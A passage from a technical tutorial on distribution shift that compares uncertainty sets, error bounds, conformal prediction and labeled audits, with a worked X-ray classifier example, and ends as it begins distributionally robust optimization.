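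This set has two weaknesses. Somebody must identify the groups in advance, and the distribution within each group stays fixed. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, object that the training cases in small groups are the least likely to be representative. If A's developers had 1,000 test cases, only about 50 would come from portable machines. Twenty errors among 50 cases are compatible with a true error rate from about 28% to 54%. Jo and colleagues therefore also let the distribution within each group move, by an amount proportional to 1/√n_g, where n_g is the number of training cases in the group. With 950 majority and 50 minority cases, the minority's distribution may move more than four times as far as the majority's.

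A developer who cannot name the groups can guard against every subpopulation above a chosen size. A distribution Q belongs to this set if it describes some slice that makes up at least a share α of the training population. In symbols,

U = { Q : Q(z) ≤ P(z)/α for every case z }

If α is 20%, the worst slice is 20 of every 100 cases. A gets 4.85 of every 100 cases wrong on average, and the worst slice contains all of those errors, so its error rate is 4.85/20 = 24.25%.

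This calculation lets us choose the slice by looking at A's mistakes, but real populations form in other ways, for instance by place or by machine. If only the type of machine determines who is in the slice, the worst slice of 20 contains all 5 minority cases and 15 majority cases. Its error rate is (5 × 40% + 15 × 3%)/20 = 12.25%, about half the rate when the slice can be chosen by A's mistakes. The gap is wider for smaller slices. The minority is 5% of the population and has an error rate of 40%, but the worst possible slice of that size has an error rate of 97%.

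### Distances between distributions

Other sets contain every distribution within some distance, or radius, of the training distribution. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. The set is

U = { Q : TV(P, Q) ≤ δ }

This set allows a share δ of cases to be replaced with any others. A's error rate can therefore rise by at most δ, and it rises by that much if every replaced case is one that A got right and every replacement is one that A gets wrong. With δ = 0.1, the worst-case error is 4.85% + 10% = 14.85%. This set suits data that may contain errors or planted cases of an unknown kind. Its weakness is that it adds the same 10 points to the error of nearly every classifier.

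The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the relative frequencies of cases change:

U = { Q : KL(Q‖P) ≤ ρ }, with KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(z)·ln( Q(z)/P(z) )

To produce as many errors as possible within the limit, Q should make all of A's errors more frequent by one common factor and all its correct cases less frequent by another. Any unevenness within either class of cases would increase the divergence without adding errors. Only the new error rate q then matters, and for ρ = 0.1 it is the larger solution of

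q·ln(q/0.0485) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/0.9515) = 0.1

At q = 0.17 the two terms are 0.213 and −0.113, which add up to 0.1, so the worst-case error is about 17%.

KL divergence has a serious limitation for new domains because it is infinite if Q includes any case that has zero probability under P. Jo and colleagues note that when the set is centred on a finite sample, the distributions in it can only reweight the cases in that sample. A type of machine absent from the sample is therefore absent from every distribution in the set, however large the radius.

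The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem because it measures how far cases have to move. Imagine turning P into Q by changing the inputs of individual cases. The type-1 Wasserstein distance, W₁(P, Q), is the smallest average change that achieves this, and the set is

U = { Q : W₁(P, Q) ≤ ρ }

To work out A's worst-case error for this set, we need its error rates on the two groups and also how far its correct cases lie from a mistake. Suppose each correct case would have to move at least 2 units to become an error and would keep its label on the way. If the average movement is at most 0.1 units, at most 0.1/2 = 5% of cases can become errors, so the worst-case error is at most 9.85%. If we used units half as long, every distance would double, and the same radius of 0.1 would allow only 2.5% of cases to become errors. A Wasserstein radius is therefore meaningless unless we state how we measure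 distance. Pixel differences are a poor choice for images, and Jo and colleagues measure distance between the features a neural network extracts.

Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, give the general formula for a loss that changes gradually:

worst-case risk ≤ R_P(f) + ρ·L

where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the inputs move. They compute L from the classifier and the loss function alone. That works if each case keeps its label as it moves, but they state the result for covariate shift, where the label depends on the new inputs. In that setting it can fail. A rule that never flags a fracture gives the same output for every X-ray, so its L is zero, and the formula implies that covariate shift cannot increase its error. Its error rate is the share of patients with fractures, however, and that can rise when the patients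 are older. The bound also needs a limit on how quickly P(Y | X) changes with X.

### Which sets can change a ranking

The table gives the worst-case error of Classifier A and of a rival that errs on 8% of both groups, for sets of the sizes used above. In the columns marked "any cases", the worst case is taken over all distributions in the set. In the others, only the proportions of the two groups may change.

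| Uncertainty set | A, any cases | A, proportions only | Rival, any cases | Rival, proportions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training distribution only | 4.85% | 4.85% | 8% | 8% |
| Total variation up to 0.1 | 14.85% | 8.55% | 18% | 8% |
| KL divergence up to 0.1 | 17.0% | 9.4% | 22.5% | 8% |
| Any subpopulation of at least 20% | 24.25% | 12.25% | 40% | 8% |
| Any mixture of the two groups | – | 40% | – | 8% |

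In both "any cases" columns, the worst-case error depends only on the average error and rises with it up to 100%, so A beats the rival in every row. For 0-1 loss, a classifier with a higher average error can never have a lower worst-case error over these sets, because the sets ignore where the errors are. Reporting worst-case error for such a set adds a safety margin to test accuracy but gives developers no new information about which classifier to prefer.

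When only the group proportions can change, the rival has the lower error in every row except the first. A's error is 3% + 37% × the minority's share, which exceeds 8% once the minority makes up more than 13.5% of cases. A Wasserstein set can also change the ranking, since two classifiers with the same error rate can differ in how far their correctly classified cases would have to move before being misclassified.

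### Shifts in only some variables

In a structured set, the developer specifies which parts of the distribution may change. The "proportions only" columns are one example. Covariate shift gives another, { Q : Q(Y | X) = P(Y | X) }, in which the inputs may have any distribution. The worst-case error for Classifier A over this set is at least 40%, because deployment could consist only of portable X-rays, or only of the hardest of them.

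Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT*, use a more flexible version. They divide a case's features into stable ones, X_S, and unstable ones, X_U, and require only that

Q(Y | X_S) = P(Y | X_S)

In a photograph of a bird, the bird's shape might be stable and the background unstable. The background may then change in any way, including in its relation to the label. Arjovsky and colleagues' example has nearly the same structure, with X₁ as the stable feature.

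For a linear classifier and a standard smooth loss, Bai and colleagues bound the risk in deployment by the sum of three terms:

- the risk on the training distribution;
- the change in risk caused by a new distribution of the stable features;
- the size of the shift in the unstable features, multiplied by the weight that the classifier gives them.

If the classifier gives the unstable features no weight, the third term is zero no matter how large the shift is. This is more informative than a general distance because it shows which part of the classifier creates the risk. However, removing the unstable features can reduce accuracy on the training distribution, where they may help predict the label.

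The weakness of structured sets is that the developer must know the structure. Bai and colleagues estimate the unstable directions from pairs of inputs that should receive the same prediction, such as the same bird against two backgrounds. If no pair varies the lighting, the pairs provide no evidence that lighting is unstable. When people adapt to a rule, the developer can get the structure from a model of which changes are worth the effort or expense to them.

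### Choosing the size of the set

Standard formulas for the radius are a poor guide to deployment. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that most of the existing theory shrinks the radius towards zero as the training sample grows. A radius chosen this way guards against an unrepresentative sample, which becomes less likely with more data, but a shift between hospitals does not get smaller when the first hospital collects more X-rays.

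Past shifts are better evidence of which shifts to guard against. Suppose A's developers have records from ten other hospitals, where the share of portable X-rays ranged from 2% to 12%. They could guard against any share up to 12%, which gives a worst-case error of 3% + 37% × 0.12 = 7.44%.

They could also use the same records to set the size of a general set. Moving from 5% to 12% portable X-rays is a total variation distance of 0.07 and a KL divergence of about 0.038. It also corresponds to a slice of 42% of the training population, since portable X-rays make up 12% of a slice that size if it contains all of them. With these sizes, A's worst-case error is 11.85% for total variation, about 11.8% for KL divergence and 11.6% for subpopulations. All three sets contain the largest shift on record, but they also contain many distributions unlike any on record, which adds about four points to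 the worst-case error.

With records from only ten hospitals, the chance that the next hospital has a higher share of portable X-rays than any of them is 1 in 11, or 9%, assuming it is a random draw from the same population of hospitals. Reducing that chance to 1% would take records from 99 hospitals. An epidemic or a change of supplier could make the random-draw assumption false.

If the set of shifts is too small, the worst-case risk can be calculated correctly and still be lower than the error in deployment, with no warning. For example, if half of the X-rays at the next hospital are portable, that hospital is outside the set, and A's error there is 21.5%, almost three times the worst-case figure of 7.44%.

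A set that is too large gives a figure that is true but useless. A total variation radius of 0.96 gives a worst-case error of 100% for A. Training for such a set can also make a classifier worse on the data it will actually meet, and Li and colleagues give a bound that shows both costs. For a classifier trained for the worst case within a Wasserstein radius r, the excess loss in deployment over the best possible classifier is at most

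L × (distance from the deployment distribution to the nearest distribution in the set) + penalty(r) + terms that do not depend on r

The first term shrinks as r grows and reaches zero once the set contains the deployment distribution. The penalty, which is the worst-case loss within the radius minus the ordinary loss, grows with r. Increasing the radius therefore helps only until the set covers the shifts that can happen.

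Choosing a radius requires some idea of how large the shift will be. Li and colleagues find that when the developer knows the shift's likely direction but not its size, a method called robust satisficing can do better. It sets an acceptable loss on the training distribution, then minimizes how fast the loss can rise above that level as distance from that distribution grows. They note that reliable learning is generally impossible without any information about the shift.

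A set that contains only the wrong kind of shift can understate worst-case risk, however large it is. Suppose the share of portable X-rays stays at 12%, but a software update changes the images and A's error on them rises from 40% to 60%. Its overall error is then 9.84%, above the 7.44% worst case for a set that allows any portable share up to 12%. Even a set that allows every mixture of the groups would put the worst case at 40%, the old error rate for a clinic with only portable machines, when that clinic would now see 60% errors.

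Conversely, a shift can be large in KL divergence and do little harm. In controlled experiments with three classes, *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) changed the label frequencies in the training data by a KL divergence of up to 0.29, and accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points on average. For Classifier A, a KL set of radius 0.29 gives a worst-case error of about 28%. In the same experiments, adding noise to the inputs did much more harm. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 lowered accuracy by about 2 points, and at 0.15 accuracy fell severely and varied widely between runs.

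### Which shifts occur in real data

Evidence about real shifts can help developers choose the kind of set. Researchers usually split a change in risk into a part due to new inputs and a part due to a new relation between inputs and labels. Let e_P(x) be the classifier's average loss on cases with inputs x in training, and e_Q(x) the same in deployment. Then, as *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) sets out,

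R_Q − R_P = ( E_Q[e_P(X)] − E_P[e_P(X)] ) + E_Q[ e_Q(X) − e_P(X) ]

The first part keeps the old loss for each input and changes only how often each input occurs. The second part measures how much the loss has changed for the inputs that now occur. Suppose that portable X-rays rise from 5% to 15% of Classifier A's cases and that its error on them rises from 40% to 50%. Its overall error then rises by 5.2 points, from 4.85% to 10.05%. If the type of machine is the only input we consider, the new proportions account for 3.7 points and the higher error on portable X-rays for 1.5.

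The split works only where training and deployment inputs overlap, since e_P(x) is undefined for inputs that never occurred in training. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined without this overlap and proposes a replacement that can be estimated from samples.

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues applied a split of this kind to tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns. Their datasets came from the US census and traffic records, and most of the shifts were between states or cities. To handle the overlap problem, they compared the two relations on inputs that were common in both places. In 87% of the 169 pairs of training and deployment data where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, a change in P(Y | X) accounted for more than half of the loss,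 although the share is given as 80% in the paper's introduction.

The last column of the table gives R² for each of the seven cases. Across thousands of classifiers with different methods and settings, R² is the share of the variation in accuracy on the new data that accuracy on the training distribution can explain.

| Prediction task and shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Share of loss from a change in P(Y given X) | R² |
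|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people (artificial) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

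Of the natural shifts, only the one over time was mainly a change in the inputs. Liu and colleagues found no strong natural covariate shift, so they created the last shift by oversampling age groups within California. When the relation between inputs and labels changed, accuracy on the training distribution poorly predicted which classifier would do best after the shift.

These figures do not show how often concept shift occurs in general, because Liu and colleagues counted only pairs with large losses and picked the targets in the table to show a wide range of changes in P(Y | X). On older benchmarks that compare demographic groups, such as white men and non-white women in census data, they found that classifiers trained on one group did almost as well on the other group as the best available classifier did.

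Some of the loss that Liu and colleagues attribute to P(Y | X) may also come from label shift, since a two-part split has no separate term for it. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) reports a strong relationship between the accuracy lost to a shift and the change in label frequencies. Developers who see a large loss on tabular data should check the label frequencies first, since label shift is much easier to correct.

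Newer work on tabular data mostly agrees that P(Y | X) changes often. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, extended the same study to 8 datasets and 172 pairs, and their 2025 revision again found changes in P(Y | X) to be the most common type of shift. They also found that training for the worst case did no better than standard training on these data. Because the team and much of the data are the same as in the earlier study, these results do not independently confirm it. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), however, classifies four of eight tasks on business sales records as mainly covariate shift and the other four as covariate shift combined with concept shift.

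The sales records also show that the distance between input distributions can be a poor guide to how accuracy changes. Three of the tasks had the same average distance between the old and new distributions of each input, 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, but accuracy fell by 8.7 points in one and rose by 13.1 and 63.4 points in the others. Accuracy can rise after a shift when the new data contain more cases of the most common classes.

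*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that covariate shift dominates in images because people label them consistently. A photograph of a cow shows a cow wherever it was taken. Tables, however, often omit variables that affect the outcome. Two people with the same age, education and occupation can have different incomes in California and Puerto Rico because of differences in the local economies that the table doesn't record. A set that fixes P(Y | X) therefore seems easier to defend for photographs than for census records. Medical images need more caution because the same reading can mean different things on different equipment, as the sepsis monitors of Butler and colleagues suggest.

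When the relation between features and labels has changed, it helps to find out which people it changed for. Liu and colleagues trained one income classifier on California and another on Puerto Rico, then looked for the people on whom the two disagreed most. These were mainly college graduates in business and education jobs. Developers who find such a group can collect new labels from it first, or look for a missing variable that would explain the difference.

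## Bounding the error on new data with few or no labels

Once a classifier is in use, its developers can collect inputs from the deployment distribution. Labels come later and cost more, because an expert has to read each X-ray or a bank has to wait years to see who repays. In the meantime, the developers have labelled cases from the training distribution P and unlabelled cases from the deployment distribution Q. What they can prove about the error on Q depends on what they assume.

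### Why unlabelled inputs are not enough

The example of the swapped cat and dog labels showed that P(Y | X) can change while the inputs stay the same. If a new hospital sends Classifier A 10,000 X-rays without diagnoses, A could be right about all of them or wrong about all of them, so the only guaranteed upper bound on its error is 100%. More X-rays without diagnoses would only make the estimate of P(X) more precise.

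Labelled cases from the old hospital help only if P(Y | X) there is related to P(Y | X) at the new one, and the error estimate depends on how they are related. In the earlier flu example, either label shift or covariate shift could explain why the share of visitors who cough rose from 18% to 26%. A classifier that flags everyone who coughs had an error rate of 10% before the change. Under label shift the rate is still 10%, since the classifier is wrong about one in ten people with flu and one in ten without it. Under covariate shift it rises to 13.9%, because half of the additional coughers don't have flu.

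### Reweighting the old test cases

Under covariate shift, the old test cases still show how often the classifier is wrong on each kind of input, and only their proportions are out of date. Importance weighting corrects the proportions by giving each old test case the weight w(x) = Q(x)/P(x):

R_Q(f) = E_P[ w(X)·ℓ(f(X), Y) ]

Suppose A's developers have 2,000 old test cases. A was wrong on 57 of the 1,900 X-rays from fixed machines and on 40 of the 100 from portable ones. If 12% of the new hospital's X-rays are portable, a portable case has weight 0.12/0.05 = 2.4 and a fixed one has weight 0.88/0.95 = 0.926. The estimated error is (40 × 2.4 + 57 × 0.926)/2,000 = 7.44%, which the developers can calculate without any labels from the new hospital.

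The method becomes unreliable when some weights are large. Suppose that 2 of the 2,000 old cases came from a type of scanner that produces half of the new hospital's X-rays. Each of the two has a weight of 500, so a mistake on either one adds 25 percentage points to the estimated error. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common measure of how much information remains. Here it is about 8, so the 2,000 old cases are no more informative than about 8 labeled cases from the new hospital.

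If half of the new hospital's X-rays come from a scanner that is absent from the old data, importance weighting leaves them out of the error estimate. The only sign of this is that the weights average about 0.5 instead of 1. Developers should check both the average weight and the effective sample size before they trust the estimate.

Developers can't count how often each image occurs, so they usually estimate the weights by training a classifier to distinguish old images from new ones. If the training data has equal numbers of each, an image to which the classifier assigns an 80% probability of being new gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. When the two hospitals' images are easy to tell apart, most old images get weights near zero and a few get very large ones.

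### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, avoid weights and do not require P(Y | X) to stay the same. Their bound applies to every classifier h in a chosen class, such as all linear rules:

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½d + sampling term + λ

- R_P(h) is the error on the training distribution, which the old labelled cases measure.
- d is a divergence between the two sets of inputs. Any two classifiers in the class disagree on some share of the old inputs and some share of the new ones. The largest gap between these two shares, over all pairs of classifiers, is ½d. Estimating it requires no labels.
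- The sampling term allows for estimating d from m unlabelled inputs from each distribution. It equals 4·√((2v·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m), where v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is, and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails.
- λ is the joint error, the lowest sum of error on P and error on Q that any single classifier in the class achieves.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. The error of h on Q is at most the error of h* on Q plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on Q. This disagreement rate is at most ½d higher than the one on P. The two classifiers disagree on P only when one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most R_P(h) + R_P(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

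Checking the assumption that λ is small requires labels from Q, but sometimes there is a good argument for it. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter for a new user. Users receive different emails but mostly agree on what spam is, so a single rule could work for all of them.

Neither a small λ nor a small divergence is enough on its own to make a new domain safe. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), even when either one is combined with covariate shift, a method that adapts to the new inputs can still have a more than 50% chance of producing a classifier that is wrong more than half the time.

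The bound is usually too loose to be useful. A linear rule with nine features has a VC dimension of 10. With 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution and 95% confidence, the sampling term alone is 57 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about two million inputs from each distribution. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions, so they would need even more.

*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) explains a further problem with the divergence. If classifiers in the class can perfectly separate the old inputs from the new ones, ½d reaches its maximum of 1 and the bound is at least 100%. This can happen even when the classifier works well on the new inputs, for instance when the images differ only in brightness. The bound is cautious because it has to hold for every classifier in the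 class and for labels chosen to make the classifier fail.

### Training a critic to disagree

Rosenfeld and Garg's method, Dis², bounds the error of a particular classifier f. The increase in f's error from P to Q is the rate at which f disagrees with the true labels on Q minus the same rate on P. The true labels on Q are unknown, so the method replaces them with the predictions of a second classifier g, called the critic. Developers train the critic to agree with f on inputs from P and to disagree with it as much as possible on inputs from Q. If the trained critic still disagrees with f on few inputs from Q, then no simple labelling rule that fits the data from P would give f a much higher error on Q.

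With n_P old and n_Q new cases held out from the critic's training, the bound is

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + [dis_Q(f, g) − dis_P(f, g)] + √( (n_P + 4n_Q)·ln(1/δ) / (2·n_P·n_Q) )

where dis is the rate of disagreement. Suppose that f has an error of 5% on old cases, and that the critic disagrees with f on 2% of old cases and 20% of new ones. With 10,000 cases of each kind and 99% confidence, the last term is 3.4 points, so the bound is 5 + 18 + 3.4 = 26.4%.

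The method assumes that the true labels would not produce a larger gap in disagreement than the critic does. Apart from sampling error, this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, so it still has to be taken on faith. But the method lets people consider whether a simple rule that fits the old labels could make f fail worse than the true labels do, instead of having to judge an abstract quantity.

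Rosenfeld and Garg tested Dis² on 11 image datasets with many shifts and several training methods, and compared it with methods that estimate accuracy from the classifier's own confidence. The table covers classifiers trained without the domain-adversarial methods described below. A bound "held" if the true error was no higher than predicted.

| Method | Average gap between predicted and true accuracy (points) | Share of cases in which the bound held |
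|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% |
| Confidence optimal transport | 6.9 | 26% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.7 | 30% |
| Dis², critic uses the network's internal features | 28.1 | 100% |
| Dis², critic uses only the network's output scores | 15.0 | 98.9% |
| Dis² on output scores, without the sampling term | 8.3 | 76% |

The confidence methods were closer on average, but they underestimated the error in at least 70% of cases, and their estimates got worse as the shift became more harmful. Rosenfeld and Garg tried adding a safety margin to these estimates, chosen to reach a set success rate on all but one dataset. On the remaining dataset, the adjusted estimates fell somewhat short of that rate, and their average gap was larger than that of Dis². Part of the gap for Dis² comes from small samples. Some shifts had as few as 68 test cases, and with that few, the sampling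 term alone is at least 18 points.

Dis² was much less reliable for domain-adversarial training, where its bound held in only 75% of cases. This kind of training teaches a network to produce features that look the same for old and new inputs. If the inputs look alike to the critic, its predictions can't match the classifier's on old inputs and differ on new ones, so the bound is low even if the network has discarded information it needed to classify the new inputs correctly.

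*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) tries to tighten the Dis² bound. Where old and new inputs overlap, Dis² trains the critic to agree with f on old inputs and disagree with it on similar new ones, which makes the critic unnecessarily pessimistic. ODD trains another classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and gives less weight to disagreement on new inputs that look old. This requires the further assumption that f is no worse on new cases than on old ones where the inputs overlap.

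In Mishra and Liu's tests, again without domain-adversarial training, the average gap was 11.9 points for ODD, down from 15.3 for Dis². The ODD bound held in 93.4% of cases and the Dis² bound in 98.9%, although both were calculated with an allowed failure rate of only 1%. With domain-adversarial training, the ODD bound held in 73% of cases. The tighter bound is therefore not clearly an improvement for a developer who needs a guarantee.

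Both methods also assume that the correct label for each input stays the same. Suppose a hospital adopts a new definition of sepsis but its patients do not change. The old and new inputs then have the same distribution, so no critic can treat them differently, and the bound stays close to the old error rate no matter how many labels have changed. The tests did not cover this failure because they used images, whose correct labels rarely change, plus one dataset of online comments in Mishra and Liu's case. In the tabular data that Liu and colleagues studied, most of the large losses came from changes in P(Y | X), so the success rates of Dis² and ODD are weak evidence that the methods work on tabular data.

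### Bounds from a transport distance

Gokavarapu and colleagues' formula adds ρ·L to the old error, where ρ is how far the inputs have moved and L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change. The formula assumes covariate shift. It also requires P(Y | X) to change gradually with X, as the example of a rule that never flags a fracture showed. Even when both conditions hold, ρ and L are hard to compute.

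*TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) warns developers when a model retrained on new data may do worse on the old patients. It relies on the same kind of penalty, with the same missing condition on the labels. L is intractable to compute exactly for a neural network, so TRACE measures how sensitive the loss is at each of a set of held-out cases and uses a high percentile, such as the 99th, as its estimate. About 1% of cases are more sensitive than the 99th percentile, and the calculation is a valid bound only if the estimate is at least as large as the true L. TRACE ranked harmful updates well in tests on images, so it is useful as a warning, but it does not guarantee a limit on the error.

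The distance is also hard to estimate from samples. Two samples from the same distribution look far apart when each case has many features, and this apparent distance shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of cases and d the number of features. With 20 features, halving it takes about a million times as many cases. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025) reduces this error by correcting the estimate with the distance between two halves of the same sample, which is due to sampling alone.

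Chen and Xia also add a term for concept shift, so their bound does not assume that P(Y | X) is fixed:

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + L_f·L₁·(distance between inputs) + L₂·(concept shift)

L_f is the fastest rate at which the classifier's output changes with the input, and L₁ and L₂ are the fastest rates at which the loss changes with the output and with the label. These constants can be large. For cross-entropy, a standard training loss, L₁ is 100 when predicted probabilities are kept between 1% and 99%. The loss then cannot exceed 4.6, so the bound is useless even if the product of L_f and the distance is only 0.05, because multiplying that by L₁ gives 5.

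One test of the bound used a small network that predicts how stable a mutated enzyme is when heated. The network was trained on the largest of 180 enzyme families and applied to the other 179. The bound followed the actual error closely. However, computing it requires measuring concept shift, the change in the relation between inputs and labels. This means pairing old cases with nearby new ones and comparing their labels, so it requires labels from each new family. Anyone who has those labels can measure the error directly, so the bound is more useful for showing how much of the error comes from new inputs and how much from concept shift.

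### Prediction sets

A classifier can also indicate uncertainty by returning a set of labels instead of one. Conformal prediction builds this set to contain the true label at a stated rate, called coverage. Each possible label for a case gets a score, with lower scores for labels that fit better. The developers compute the score of the true label for 99 held-out cases and use the 90th smallest as the threshold. For a new case, the set contains every label that scores at or below the threshold. If the new case comes from the same distribution as the 99, its true label's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores, so the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time.

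The same idea can control other losses, such as the share of tumours missed. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, 2026) studied losses that may rise or fall as the prediction sets get larger. They prove that, when choosing among 100 thresholds, the expected loss exceeds its target by at most 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 held-out cases and 1.8 with 10,000.

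All of these guarantees depend on new cases resembling the held-out ones. Under covariate shift, developers can restore the guarantees by weighting the held-out cases, but large weights are again a problem. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured coverage without a correction. With a 90% target, they compared one threshold for all classes with a separate threshold for each class, using only labels from the training distribution. All figures except the number of classes are coverage in percent.

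| Task and shift | Classes | All cases, one threshold | Worst class, one threshold | Worst class, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions, new people | 60 | 88.1 | 69.9 | 77.2 |
| Human actions, new dataset and sensor | 5 | 50.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Objects, corrupted images | 100 | 83.8 | 38.7 | 66.9 |
| Objects, clip art to photographs | 65 | 98.1 | 19.2 | 86.4 |
| Objects, sketches to photographs | 345 | 97.2 | 45.6 | 61.7 |

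Average coverage can be high even when the prediction sets usually miss one class. In the shift from clip art to photographs, coverage was 98.1% overall but 19.2% for the worst class. Separate thresholds usually helped, but not with the new sensor. In the shift from sketches to photographs, they increased the average set size from 4.9 to 13.9 labels.

Han and colleagues prove that, in general, no method without new labels can produce prediction sets that cover a class and are no larger than necessary. They construct two deployment distributions with the same inputs, but in one of them the class also includes cases that the classifier scores badly. A method that sees no labels must return the same sets for both distributions, so if those sets cover the class in both, they are larger than necessary in one.

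### Auditing with labels

The most reliable way to bound the error on new data is to label a random sample from the deployment distribution. If the true error rate is e, the probability of finding no errors in n random cases is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 5% and 59 cases, this probability is 0.95^59 = 4.85%. An audit that finds no errors in 59 cases therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5%. If it finds one error, 93 cases are needed for the same conclusion, and if it finds two, 124.

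Auditing a random labeled sample of the new data requires no assumption about the type or size of the shift, and it can replace a much more elaborate calculation. By Hoeffding's inequality, 103 random labels are enough to show, with 99% confidence, that the true error rate is at most 15 points above the rate found in the audit. Dis² also had an average gap of 15 points at that confidence level, but it needed an assumption that cannot be checked without labels. Label-free bounds are mainly useful where labels are slow or expensive to get, or for deciding which of many hospitals to audit first.

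An audit's result applies only to the period the cases came from. It is valid only if the labels are correct, the developers did not use the audited cases to adjust the classifier, and the cases are a random sample of all cases. If radiologists recheck only the X-rays that the classifier flags, the audit cannot reveal missed fractures. A bank has a harder problem, because it can find out whether it wrongly rejects people only by lending to some applicants it would normally reject.

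An overall error rate can also be the wrong thing to audit. If only 2% of patients have a disease, a classifier that never flags anyone would often pass the 59-case test. Showing that a classifier misses fewer than 5% of the sick requires 59 sick patients, and finding that many takes a random sample of about 2,950.

Guarantees for every class at once need even more labels. For 90% coverage of a single class with 95% confidence, the formula behind the 59-case rule gives 29 labels. Han and colleagues require the guarantee to hold for all classes together, so they divide the allowed 5% chance of failure among the classes. With 60 classes, their method needs at least 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total. If a class has fewer than 74, the method can only return prediction sets that always include that class.

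The sets can still be large when this minimum is met. With 79 labels per class, the audited sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary thresholds set on the same labels, which lack the joint guarantee. With 149 labels per class, they were still 2.25 times as large. To estimate each of K thresholds to within ε, the total number of labels must grow in proportion to K·log(K)/ε², so halving ε requires four times as many labels.

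Rare classes further increase the number of labels needed when cases are drawn at random. In a simulation with 345 classes, each class needed 91 labels to get a usable threshold. When the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, labeling 345 × 91 randomly drawn cases still left, on average, 59% of the classes without one.

Unlabelled cases can make a small audit more precise. In prediction-powered inference, a second model predicts which of the classifier's answers are wrong, and the audit corrects that model's average mistake. Suppose the second model predicts an error rate of 8% on 10,000 unlabelled cases. On 200 audited cases it predicts 7%, but the audit finds 9%. The corrected estimate is 8% + (9% − 7%) = 10%. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) warns that if the inputs are distributed differently in the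 labelled and unlabelled cases, the analysis has to correct for this covariate shift.

*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes cases in which retraining on a few new labels backfires. If the only change is that some labels are now randomly wrong, a flexible model retrained on a small sample may fit the noise and become overconfident. If developers instead keep the old classifier and use the labels to measure how often it is right, they need to estimate only one number.

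Knowing the share of positive cases in a group can sometimes replace individual labels. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) adapts classifiers using two unlabelled batches that have different shares of positive cases but the same distribution of inputs within each label. If the shares are known, such batches can also be used to measure a classifier's error rates. Suppose that 10% of the patients at one clinic and 40% at another are ill, and that the classifier flags 17% of patients at the first and 38% at the second. If s is the sensitivity and u the false positive rate, then 0.1s + 0.9u = 0.17 and 0.4s + 0.6u = 0.38. Solving these equations gives s = 80% and u = 10%, without a diagnosis for any individual patient. The calculation fails if illness looks different at the two clinics.

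## Training a classifier for its worst case

An audit can reveal that a classifier fails on one group of cases, as Classifier A does on portable X-rays. Its developers can then retrain it with that failure in mind. Standard training (ERM) minimizes the average loss, so a group that makes up 5% of the data has little influence on the result. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimizes the worst-case risk over an uncertainty set U instead:

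min over θ of [ max over Q in U of R_Q(f_θ) ]

where θ stands for the model's parameters.

### A game between weights and model

The formula describes a two-player game. One player chooses the parameters to make the loss small, and the other chooses a distribution from U to make it large, usually by putting more weight on some training cases and less on others. Training alternates between updating the parameters and updating the distribution.

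The uncertainty set U limits which distributions the second player can choose. If U contains every subpopulation that makes up at least 20% of the population, the second player puts all the weight on the 20% of cases with the highest loss, many of which may have wrong labels. The worst-case 0-1 loss over such a set ranks classifiers in the same order as average error, so training against it would give no advantage over ERM.

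Group DRO allows the second player to choose only a mixture of known groups:

min over θ of [ max over q of Σ q_g·R_g(θ) ], with every q_g ≥ 0 and Σ q_g = 1

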